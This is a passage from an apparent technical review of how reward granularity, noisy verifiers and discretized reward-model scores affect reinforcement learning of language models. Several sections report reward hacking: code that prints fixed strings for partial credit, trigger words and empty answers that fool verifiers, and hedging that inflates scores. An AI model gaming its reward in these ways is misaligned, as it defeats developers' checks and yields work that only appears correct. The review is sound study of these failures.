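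Garg and colleagues think small amounts of partial credit on the finer scale gave the model a weak learning signal. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the scale also determined which answers the model could give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only the judge used the scale, and the trained model still wrote ordinary answers. The result from *CoRPO* is therefore relevant to training AI judges but is weaker evidence about how finely a judge should grade other models.

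The study also finds that standard GRPO can reinforce failures when rewards are graded. This can't happen with pass/fail rewards, because a failure never earns more than the average. On the four-point scale, the model earned 1 for rating the correct solution at least 3 points higher, 0.5 for rating it 1 or 2 points higher, −1 for a tie or for rating the wrong solution up to 2 points higher, and −2 for a larger error. In one group, the average reward was −1.125. An attempt that slightly favoured the wrong solution earned −1, which was above average, so GRPO made this mistake more likely. In a batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures that GRPO reinforced.

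Garg and colleagues solve this by keeping the graded rewards but never letting the baseline fall below 0, the minimum reward they set for a correct choice. The attempt in the example then gets an advantage of −1 instead of +0.125. For a model trained on programming, this raised accuracy on mathematics from 60.2% to 61.7% but lowered it on programming from 67.1% to 65.5%. These differences are small, but the method lets a developer stop rewarding failures without giving up the extra reward levels.

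### Graded rewards based on correct answers

The other comparisons found little overall difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*R3S*, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Part of the training taught the model to translate English problems into these languages. To grade a translation, the model tried to solve the translated problem six times. The binary reward was 1 if at least one attempt succeeded. The graded reward was 1 if the success rate was less than 20 percentage points below the rate for the English original, 0.5 if the gap was larger but at least one attempt succeeded, and 0 if every attempt failed.

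The model solved 47.4% of test problems in the five languages after training with the binary reward and 46.8% after training with the graded one. Liu and colleagues do not report variation between runs, but changing the length of the hints used elsewhere in training moved the result by up to 0.5 points, so the 0.6-point gap is probably within noise. Even removing translation training lowered the result by only 2.8 points, so the form of the translation reward could not have made a large difference.

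They suggest that the graded reward may have suffered from estimating success rates from so few attempts. A calculation supports this. Training used only problems that the model had solved at least twice in six attempts in English. If the model solves one of these problems half the time, both in English and in a perfect translation, the graded reward would give the translation only half the reward about 20% of the time by bad luck, while the binary reward would wrongly give it 0 less than 2% of the time. The middle level therefore adds many errors along with information about quality.

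In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine and a Python interpreter. One version got a reward of 1 only if its final answer matched the reference answer. The other got a graded reward for word overlap with the reference answer, called token-level F1. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. For example, if the reference is "Barack Hussein Obama" and the model answers "Barack Obama", these shares are 100% and 67%, and the reward is 0.8.

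Averaged over five benchmarks, the exact-match version scored 48.0 and the graded version 48.2, but some individual benchmarks showed larger differences, in both directions. The graded version did better on two benchmarks of factual questions, with 41.6 against 40.4 on HotpotQA and 22.9 against 21.1 on MuSiQue. Both gaps are at least twice the sum of the reported uncertainties. The graded version did worse on GSM8K and FinQA, where the answers are numbers. Kumar and colleagues explain that an answer with one wrong digit can still share many words with the reference. "4.5 million" would get half credit for "4.2 million", although it is wrong.

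A graded reward therefore helped on questions where a partly matching answer was usually close to correct, and hurt on questions where it usually wasn't. A developer training on both kinds of question could use a different reward for each.

Coarse rewards are also less of a handicap in the study's method than in GRPO, because Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from the model's progress so far. If the critic predicts a 30% chance of success and the answer fails, the model learns from the difference even if all its other attempts fail too. How training credited each step mattered much more than the number of reward levels. With the same exact-match reward, crediting each step for the change it made in the critic's prediction gave an average score of 48.0, while crediting each step based on the final outcome gave 40.9.

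### One mark for the whole answer

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read a whole rubric and give one overall mark. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, the study's medical benchmark, the model scored 0.263 after training with a five-level scale and 0.254 with a seven-level scale. The 95% intervals are about ±0.01 on the full set of English questions and ±0.02 on a subset of 1,000, so the gap of 0.009 is probably noise. The untrained model scored 0.257 on the full set and 0.266 on the subset, so neither scale seems to have improved the model much.

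These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs. Another experiment in the study suggests how large that variation might be. Two judges graded each answer, and training ignored answers on which they strongly disagreed. The score was 0.314 when no answers were ignored, 0.273 when 2% were ignored and 0.330 when 5% were ignored. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% would lower the score so much when ignoring 5% raises it, so differences of several hundredths may arise by chance.

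Changing the judge had a larger effect than switching between five and seven levels. With the same rubric and method, five judges produced HealthBench scores from 0.296 to 0.339.

The study also tested a way to get a finer reward without adding levels to the scale. A language model calculates a probability for each possible mark before it gives one, and the method uses the expected mark as the reward. If the model assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3, the expected mark is 3.6, and if it assigns 90% and 10% for another answer, the expected mark is 3.9. Both answers would normally get a 4. The method also gives more weight to a judge whose probabilities are concentrated on one mark.

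With two judges, this method scored 0.364 when it ignored answers they strongly disagreed on, compared with 0.295 for ordinary whole-number marks. When it included those answers, it scored 0.330, slightly less than with either judge alone. The two methods also combined the judges' marks differently, so the gain can't be attributed to the finer reward alone.

The table collects the main comparisons.

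| Study | What the scale measured | Coarser reward | Finer reward | Is the gap larger than noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, stronger judge | Each rubric item | True/false: won 1 of 8 | 0–10: won 7 of 8 | In 3 of 8 comparisons, all favouring 0–10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, weaker judge | Each rubric item | True/false: won 5 of 8 | 0–10: won 3 of 8 | In 2 of 8 comparisons, one for each scale |
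| Garg and colleagues | Solutions rated by the trained model | Four ratings: 0.56 | Eleven ratings: 0.37 | Probably, but variation between runs is unknown |
| Liu and colleagues, *R3S* | Translations | Two levels: 47.4 | Three levels: 46.8 | Probably not |
| Kumar and colleagues | Final answers | Exact match: 48.0 | Word overlap: 48.2 | Not on average, but yes on some benchmarks |
| Liu and colleagues, *Judging the Judges* | Whole answers | Five levels: 0.263 | Seven levels: 0.254 | Probably not |

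### A pass mark that almost no answer reached

Most of these comparisons used rewards that the model could earn reasonably often. A much stricter reward can fail completely, as a pass/fail reward did in Ahmadi and colleagues' work on heart medicine, where only 21 of 6,000 answers earned it. The model wrote six answers to each prompt, which makes 1,000 groups. At least 979 of them contained no pass, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

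Answers don't have to be bad to pass this rarely. If an answer has an independent 57% chance of meeting each of ten rubric items, it will meet all ten only about 0.4% of the time.

Ahmadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with four kinds of graded reward and tested it on 500 heart-related questions. The model's accuracy before training was 0.362.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted share of rubric items | 0.396 |
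| One overall mark from the judge | 0.412 |
| Hybrid reward | 0.498 |
| Reward with a bonus for long rubrics | 0.502 |

The overall mark is coarser than the weighted share, but their results differ by an amount well within the 95% intervals of about ±0.04. The last two rewards did significantly better than the first two, by about 0.1. All four give partial credit, so the gains must come from other features of the design.

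Ahmadi and colleagues credit the best result partly to the bonus, which gives larger rewards for doing well on prompts with many rubric items. But they used GRPO's standard formula, which cancels out any bonus that multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same number. The bonus can therefore help only by changing the relative gaps between answers to the same prompt, for example by giving extra credit to the most complete ones.

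### Credit for code that merely runs

Partial credit can fail if it is too easy to earn. *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on training models to write code in less common programming languages, describes a reward of 0.2 for code that ran but did not solve the task. The model exploited this reward by writing programs that printed a fixed string.

Such a program can easily be the model's best choice. Suppose an honest attempt solves the task 5% of the time, runs but gives wrong results 35% of the time, and crashes the other 60%. Its average reward is 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.12, while a program that prints a fixed string always earns 0.2. At the same crash rate, honest attempts would have to solve the task more than 15% of the time to earn more. As in the stalling theorem, an easy, mediocre answer can displace a better one that the model rarely writes.

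Reducing the partial reward to 0.02 would make honest attempts the better choice on average, but GRPO's standard formula could still favour the trick. Among groups of eight honest attempts, 66% of the groups would contain no correct program. If one failed attempt in such a group ran and the other seven crashed, the formula would reinforce the one that ran as strongly as a lone correct program in another group. This would happen whether the partial reward was 0.2 or 0.02.

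The partial credit in the heart-medicine study was safer because each rubric item described something a good answer should contain. Code has to run to solve a task, but a program that ignores the task can also run, so running alone doesn't show progress.

### Length penalties reverse small differences

Developers often subtract a length penalty from the reward, because judges tend to favour long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge increased the average length of answers from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. Adding a length penalty reduced the average to 1,815 and raised the score on the 1,000-question subset from 0.296 to 0.314.

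A penalty can also make training discourage an answer it would otherwise have reinforced. This is more likely with fine rewards because the gaps between answers' rewards are smaller. In the following example, two long answers lose 0.1 points each and two short ones lose nothing. The pass mark is 0.72, and a pass earns 1. The last four columns show each reward minus the group's average.

| Answer | Score | Fine reward, no penalty | Fine reward, with penalty | Pass/fail, no penalty | Pass/fail, with penalty |
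|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.80 | +0.075 | +0.025 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Long | 0.75 | +0.025 | −0.025 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Short | 0.70 | −0.025 | +0.025 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Short | 0.65 | −0.075 | −0.025 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

The penalty reverses the update for the two middle answers under fine rewards, but it reverses no updates under pass/fail rewards because a penalty of 0.1 is small compared with the gap of 1 between a pass and a fail. Measurements showed the same pattern, with length penalties reversing the direction of learning 11.73% of the time under fine rewards and 0.30% under coarse ones.

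Some reversals may be what the developer wants, since a slightly worse answer at half the length can be better overall. The developer then has to set the penalty according to how much quality they would give up for a shorter answer. If the scores are noisy, though, the penalty may outweigh most of the differences the judge can detect.

Length penalties cause a different problem with pass/fail rewards. If all four answers in the example passed, their rewards would be 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, and GRPO would give the long answers an advantage of −1 and the short ones +1. Without the penalty, all four advantages would be zero, so the model would learn only to be brief from this group. That may be useful when every answer is correct, but if every answer failed, training would reinforce the short failures. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to answers that pass.

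### What developers advise

Developers' published advice depends on the problem they were trying to solve. Verma recommends partial credit when rewards are stuck at zero, as the pass/fail reward in the heart-medicine study nearly was. StepFun dropped its middle reward because judges disagreed about it. Garg and colleagues chose the four-point scale for the rest of their experiments after seeing that it made their model much more consistent.

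Ahmadi and colleagues give the most explicit advice for GRPO. They recommend a reward that differs whenever answers differ in quality, always rises as rubric performance improves, and keeps partial credit. They also left out prompts with fewer than four rubric items, because short rubrics tend to produce rewards that barely separate the answers. Their advice assumes that the judge can recognize these differences in quality. The translation work in *R3S* suggests a simpler reward when the grade rests on only a few attempts, because six attempts are usually enough to tell whether a model can solve a problem at all but not to measure its success rate to within 20 percentage points.

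## Training experiments with faulty evaluators

All evaluators make mistakes. To study the effects, some researchers have trained models with deliberately unreliable verifiers, and others have used reward models that score equally good answers differently. Training with pass/fail rewards still works when there are many random errors, but it can fail completely when the model learns to trigger an error. Continuous scores can also mislead a model, and grouping them into a few levels with well-chosen cutoffs sometimes helps.

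### How random errors shrink a pass/fail signal

Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 20% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.2. The gap between them is 0.7, while a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call J Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that it determines the direction in which GRPO moves a model. Correct answers pass more often than incorrect ones by exactly J, so their average advantage is higher by J times the difference between the advantages of a pass and a fail. In a large group where a share q of the answers pass, that difference is 1/√(q(1 − q)), and therefore

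average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of incorrect answers = J/√(q(1 − q))

The square root is always positive, so the sign depends only on J. If J is positive, training makes correct answers more likely. If J is zero, as when a verifier passes half of all answers at random, training favors neither correct nor incorrect answers. If J is negative, incorrect answers pass more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

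In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and a smaller J only delays it. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. This assumes that the AI model sometimes answers correctly from the start and that the developer does not penalize it for moving away from its starting point. Many developers do add such a penalty, known as a KL penalty. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, at a lower accuracy when J is smaller. Random errors can therefore lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

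### Tests with deliberately wrong verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They ran each program's tests and changed some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy |
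|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of the change matched the sign of J in every case, and accuracy rose with J. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have reached the clean run's accuracy. Accuracy also collapsed much faster at J = −0.1 than it improved at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and gives a reward of 0 even if they were heading toward a correct result. That would make J still more negative.

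In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The model's low starting accuracy can explain this. With groups of eight answers and 12.8% of answers correct, a perfect verifier gives correct answers an average advantage 2.26 higher than incorrect ones. The gap falls to 0.75 with only the false negatives and 0.60 with only the false positives. Passes are rare when there are only false negatives, so each one gets a large advantage, but when there are only false positives, most passes go to wrong programs. By the same calculation, false negatives do more harm when a model is usually right.

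*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

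J can also mislead in the other direction. Another study in the review trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the benchmark's problems. A higher score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward is good.

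Errors with the same J can also have different effects, depending on how they are spread over a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, so the share of tests passed had four possible values. They reversed 10% of the test results in several ways, all of which give a J of 0.8. When they reversed the results for all eight answers to a prompt together, the final validation score was 0.883, close to the 0.884 without errors. Reversing the results of individual answers lowered it to 0.863, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

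Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is 0.9A − 0.1A = 0.8A, so on average the model gets a weaker version of the right update. A group whose answers are all tied stays tied after a reversal, but independent errors can break the tie. With a 10% error rate per answer, 57% of all-correct groups would contain at least one wrong verdict. If exactly one verdict is wrong, GRPO gives the misjudged answer an advantage of −2.65. These mistaken updates cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

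When Plesner and colleagues reversed up to 20% of whole groups, their model's score fell by less than one point on average. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each verifier had only one run, and the two differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

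### Errors that the model can trigger

The formula for J assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but an exploitable error depends on something else that the model can control. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the verifier also passed any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with this verifier solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier.

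J would not have predicted this. Suppose that at first 1% of the model's correct answers and 1% of its incorrect answers contain the word. The verifier then wrongly passes about 1% of incorrect answers, so J is 0.99. But answers with the word always pass, so they have a positive advantage in every group that also contains a fail, and they become more common. Once every answer contains the word, every answer passes, so J and all the advantages are zero. The updates then no longer train the model to solve problems or to stop using the word.

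The harm depended on how much a trigger raised the expected reward and how often the model initially produced it. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. For example, if honest answers pass 60% of the time, a trigger that passes 50% of the time is below average, so training discourages it.

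Similar failures have happened with AI judges that nobody sabotaged. In one study in the review, a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, a judge passed or failed mathematics answers, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge passed. Pass/fail rewards limit how much a trick can earn, but a trick that works still earns full marks, so a coarse reward is not safe in itself.

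Some false positives do little harm because the model never learns to exploit them. The tests for a common set of Python problems accept some incorrect programs. In one study, this inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

Models can also exploit false negatives by learning to avoid them. When a verifier rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Its answers could still be correct, but the reward had changed its behavior in a way the designer would not normally want.

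A verifier's errors depend partly on what it checks. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, so J was about 0.50. Gupta and Joshi found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers and language models mostly err by accepting incorrect ones, though there are exceptions. Replacing a rule with an AI judge can therefore make the reward easier to exploit, even if both give only 0 or 1.

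An exploitable verifier can be repaired, but it is hard to repair completely. In the study with empty answers, fine-tuning the judge on known tricks cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42, but a new search still found tricks that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating the faulty verifier with a correct one. Using the correct one every tenth step was enough to reduce a plateau in training to a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

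The evidence for these patterns comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Scores that differ for equally good answers

Continuous scores seldom tie, even when the answers are equally good, a weakness that correct pass/fail verdicts don't have. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that developers overlook this weakness because most tests of reward models use only pairs in which one answer is better. They propose measuring two separate abilities.

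- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that, of two answers of different quality, the reward model gives the better one a higher score.
- **Specificity** is the probability that it gives two equally good answers the same score. Oversensitivity is one minus this.

Both measures can include a tolerance, so that scores closer together than a chosen distance count as equal.

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several players won a title that year, and naming any of them is correct. The table shows scores from Skywork V1, a leading reward model, for seven of the eight answers they tried. The advantages are what GRPO would calculate if these seven answers formed a group.

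| Answer | Correct? | Score | Advantage from score | Advantage from a correct pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | +1.39 | +0.63 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | +1.34 | +0.63 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | +0.52 | +0.63 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | −0.81 | −1.58 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
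| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | −1.20 | −1.58 |

Cabal and Farah won the men's doubles, but training on these scores would make the model less likely to give either name. Djokovic's score is 18 points above Farah's, although both answers are correct. Farah's score is less than 3 points above that of Hingis, who won nothing that year. With a tolerance of 3 points, Viswanathan and colleagues report 83% discriminative ability and 25% specificity for Skywork V1 on all eight answers.

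A pass mark between −15.4 and −18.8 would grade six of these seven answers correctly. It would still fail Farah, a correct answer that the reward model ranks below a wrong one. Discretizing scores can remove differences between them but can't correct their order.

Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be oversensitive. Suppose all answers are either good or bad. Bad ones score anywhere from 45 to 55 and good ones anywhere from 55 to 65, with all scores in each range equally likely. Every good answer then beats every bad one, but two good answers almost never get the same score. A tolerance helps with this but also hides some real differences. If the tolerance is a fraction ε of the 10-point distance between the two averages, then

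discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²

A larger tolerance lowers discriminative ability and raises specificity. Their average is highest, at 5/6, when ε is 2/3, a tolerance of about 6.7 points. Discriminative ability is then 7/9 and specificity is 8/9. A single cutoff at 55 does better, because it gives all good answers one reward and all bad answers another, so both measures equal 1.

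The cutoff does better because the example assumes that quality has only two levels and that someone knows where the boundary is. The example also assumes that the two ranges of scores don't overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a cutoff halfway between the averages still gives the higher combined score if errors follow a normal distribution, but the benefit can be much smaller. If the standard deviation of the errors is half the distance between the averages, the cutoff scores 0.72 and the best tolerance scores 0.68.

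The combined score may also exaggerate the value of the cutoff for training. In this last case, the cutoff puts the better answer strictly ahead in only 71% of unequal pairs, while the raw scores do so in 92%. The combined score gives a tie between equally good answers the same credit as a correct ranking of unequal ones. It also treats any gap above the tolerance as a full mistake, whereas in GRPO a small gap usually has a small effect unless the whole group has similar scores.

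Razin and colleagues found that low reward variance slows learning. The theorem is compatible with this finding because clustering is meant to remove only the variance between equally good answers.

### Finding the levels with dropout

A developer doesn't know where the boundaries between levels of quality lie. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers, using the reward model's own uncertainty. Their method has four steps:

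1. Score each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal signals each time. This technique is called dropout. The spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of how uncertain the score is.
2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their true scores are within a set distance of each other, treating the errors as normally distributed.
3. Group the answers into clusters so that this probability is above a set threshold for every pair in a cluster.
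4. Give the lowest cluster the lowest whole-number reward, the next cluster one more, and so on.

The number of reward levels therefore depends on how much the answers differ. Eight similar answers could all tie, while eight very different ones could each get a separate reward. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but the distance and the threshold have to be chosen. Viswanathan and colleagues chose them using 13 handwritten prompts with answers labelled by quality. For Skywork V1, they used a distance of 10 points and a threshold of 80%.

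Suppose, for illustration, that each Wimbledon score has a standard deviation of 2 points. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, and the probability that their true scores are within 10 points of each other is 86%, so they can share a cluster. Djokovic and Cabal are 14.1 points apart, and the probability is 7%, so they cannot. The method would sort the seven answers into two clusters, one with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh and the other with everyone else. Farah would no longer rank below Sock, and the model would not be trained to prefer Djokovic to Hsieh. But Cabal, whose raw score was higher than those of the two wrong answers, would tie with them.

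Viswanathan and colleagues measured this trade-off on the part of RewardBench 2 that includes prompts with several equally good answers. They compared the clusters with the raw scores and with a pass/fail reward that split the answers at their median score. The table gives the average of discriminative ability and specificity, in percent.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Median split | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
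| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 62.9 | 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 70.7 |

The median split did worse than the raw scores for every reward model. It raised specificity but cut discriminative ability to about two thirds, because it passes half of the answers regardless of how many are correct. If six of eight answers are correct, it fails at least two correct ones. So using fewer levels helps only if the boundaries between them suit the answers.

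Clustering raised GRM's specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. It also lowered all four reward models' scores on the benchmark's usual measure, which gives credit mainly for ranking every good answer above every bad one.

### Training on clustered rewards

A benchmark can't show whether clustering produces better language models, so Viswanathan and colleagues also ran two sets of training experiments. The first used a deliberately flawed reward model. In most of its training examples, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions, but in 10% or 20% of them, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" instead of confident ones.

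With 20% of such examples, a model trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. It eventually answered a riddle with text that repeated "possibly" again and again. A model trained on clusters hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions, as one would expect if hedging usually raised a score only slightly, because a small increase doesn't change the reward when the answer stays in the same cluster. With 10%, the decline under the raw scores was milder.

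Viswanathan and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits extreme scores. It worked well when 10% of the examples favoured hedging but very badly at 20%. Clipping preserves the small differences between ordinary scores, so the model can still gain from hedging.

The second set of experiments used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary prompts, with the four reward models from the benchmark test. The experiments covered both a weak and a strong KL penalty, and tested the trained models on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. This gave 24 comparisons between clustered and raw rewards, each based on three runs. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and not significantly worse in any.

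The absence of significant losses is encouraging, but it is partly due to the small number of runs. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, average accuracy on one set of mathematics problems was 51.6% with raw rewards and 33.4% with clusters. The difference was not significant because one failed run raised the standard deviation to 28 points. In that run, the model answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred under raw rewards. Skywork V2 also gained the least from clustering overall.

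All the experiments used one language model and one training algorithm, so it is unclear whether the results hold for others. Viswanathan and colleagues did not train with the median split, or with a simple rule that treats nearby scores as ties, so the experiments can't show whether the dropout step is needed. Clustering also replaces the original gaps between scores with whole steps, which may account for some of the benefit. Clustering slowed training by about 15%.

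### Bounding or discounting fine scores

A developer can also try to reduce reward hacking without discretization. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, keep a continuous reward but limit its range. They subtract the score of a reference answer and put the result through a function that rises steeply around zero and then flattens out:

reward = 1/(1 + e^−(score − reference score))

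An answer that scores the same as the reference answer receives a reward of 0.50, and one that scores a point higher receives 0.73. Raising the score from five points above the reference to six adds only 0.004. The model can therefore gain a lot of reward by improving on the reference but almost none by pushing an already high score higher, and Fu and colleagues found reward hacking most likely at those high scores.

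The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning and had an AI judge compare its answers with those it gave before this training. When trained on raw scores, the model won 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length, because reward hacking had ruined it. It won 70.8% with the bounded reward and 67.0% when scores were rescaled between the lowest and highest seen so far. When scores were clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean, it won 0.0%, possibly because the clipping limits rise with the average score, so the model can keep raising its reward.

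These results come from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a critic, as Kumar and colleagues' method does. Large, variable rewards are hard for a critic to predict, and Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to a more stable critic. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO also undoes some of the compression, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has just two answers, five and six points above the reference, their bounded rewards differ by only 0.004, but their advantages are still −1 and +1. Putting both answers in one cluster would make their advantages zero.

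Another approach is to keep the scores but give less weight to the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would reverse the sign of each answer's advantage. Answers whose signs could easily reverse then count for less in the update.

In tests on summarization and instruction following, Ono and colleagues' method won more comparisons than the alternatives in most settings. Like clustering, it reduces the influence of small and perhaps meaningless differences in score. But it mainly affects answers near the group's average, while clustering treats two answers with close scores as equal wherever they fall in the group.

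### Keeping the order but not the gaps

Another way to simplify a reward is to replace scores with ranks, which removes how far apart the scores are but keeps every distinction between answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether this stops a judge from passing on an irrelevant preference.

Kim and Choi trained language models that wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, with no mention of animals. The judge was usually a copy of the same model that had been given a favourite animal, for example by a prompt saying that it loved elephants. The reward for a list was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would have written it. Kim and Choi compared two models trained in the same way under judges with different favourite animals. In 17 of 46 set-ups, each model shifted detectably towards its own judge's animal. The shifts were small. The relative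 probability of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between the two models, and the shifts rarely changed the models' answers.

In two set-ups, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values from −3.5 for the lowest to +3.5 for the highest. This made no detectable difference to how much of the judge's preference the model learned. When they trained both models on the average of the two judges' scores, the effect disappeared. The model had therefore learned the preference from the order in which the judge ranked its answers. Each test used only eight pairs of runs, so replacing the scores might still have had an effect too small to detect.

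The result shows that removing the gaps between scores is not enough to stop a hidden preference from transferring, but it doesn't test coarse rewards, because eight ranks are as fine as a reward for eight answers can be. Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders but only 254 possible patterns of passes and fails that include at least one of each. A pass/fail reward can therefore convey less about a hidden preference, though the preference could still affect which borderline answers pass. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any set-up where the judge was a different model from the one being trained, so a developer worried about hidden preferences may gain more by changing the judge than by changing the scale.

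## Which grading results carry over to AI training

Before an essay is graded, a student estimates how much the grade would improve with more work and decides whether the work is worth it. A language model in training usually doesn't do this. Training changes the model only after its answers are graded, and only based on the answers it happened to write.

Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists and AI researchers use words such as "agent", "learning" and "policy" to mean different things. "Reward" can cause the same confusion. In the economic models of grading, a reward is something a person wants, while in training it is a number that sets the direction and size of an update.

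*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) uses contract theory to study how a customer should pay a company for a language model's answers when checking them is expensive. In theory, the customer could cut the cost of checking almost to zero by checking very rarely and promising an enormous payment for a good result. Similarly, a student who cared only about the average reward would work just as hard if the teacher marked 1% of essays and made each mark count 100 times as much. But if an evaluator scored only 1% of a model's answers and gave the rest zero, 92% of groups of eight would contain no scored answer, and the model would learn nothing from them. Larger rewards wouldn't help, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so a lone reward of 100 has the same effect as a lone reward of 1.

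The table compares the main grading results with their closest counterparts in training, for a model that doesn't think about its reward.

| Result for students | Closest counterpart in training | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| They work to outrank classmates | GRPO compares answers within a group | No, only the arithmetic is similar |
| They gain most from work near the pass mark | Prompts with both passes and fails teach the most | Yes |
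| They work less when sure to pass | Prompts that the model always passes | Only with a length penalty |
| Weak candidates avoid a revealing test | None, since a model can't opt out | No |
| Coarse grades hide who is better | Choosing prompts, answers or model versions by score | Yes |
| They learn only what the test checks | Programs that satisfy only the tests | Yes, but usually without planning |
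| They collect easy marks | Answers that earn only partial credit | Yes |
| Two pay levels can be best when evaluation is subjective | Discretized rewards | The form does, but the reason differs |

### Models that think about their grader

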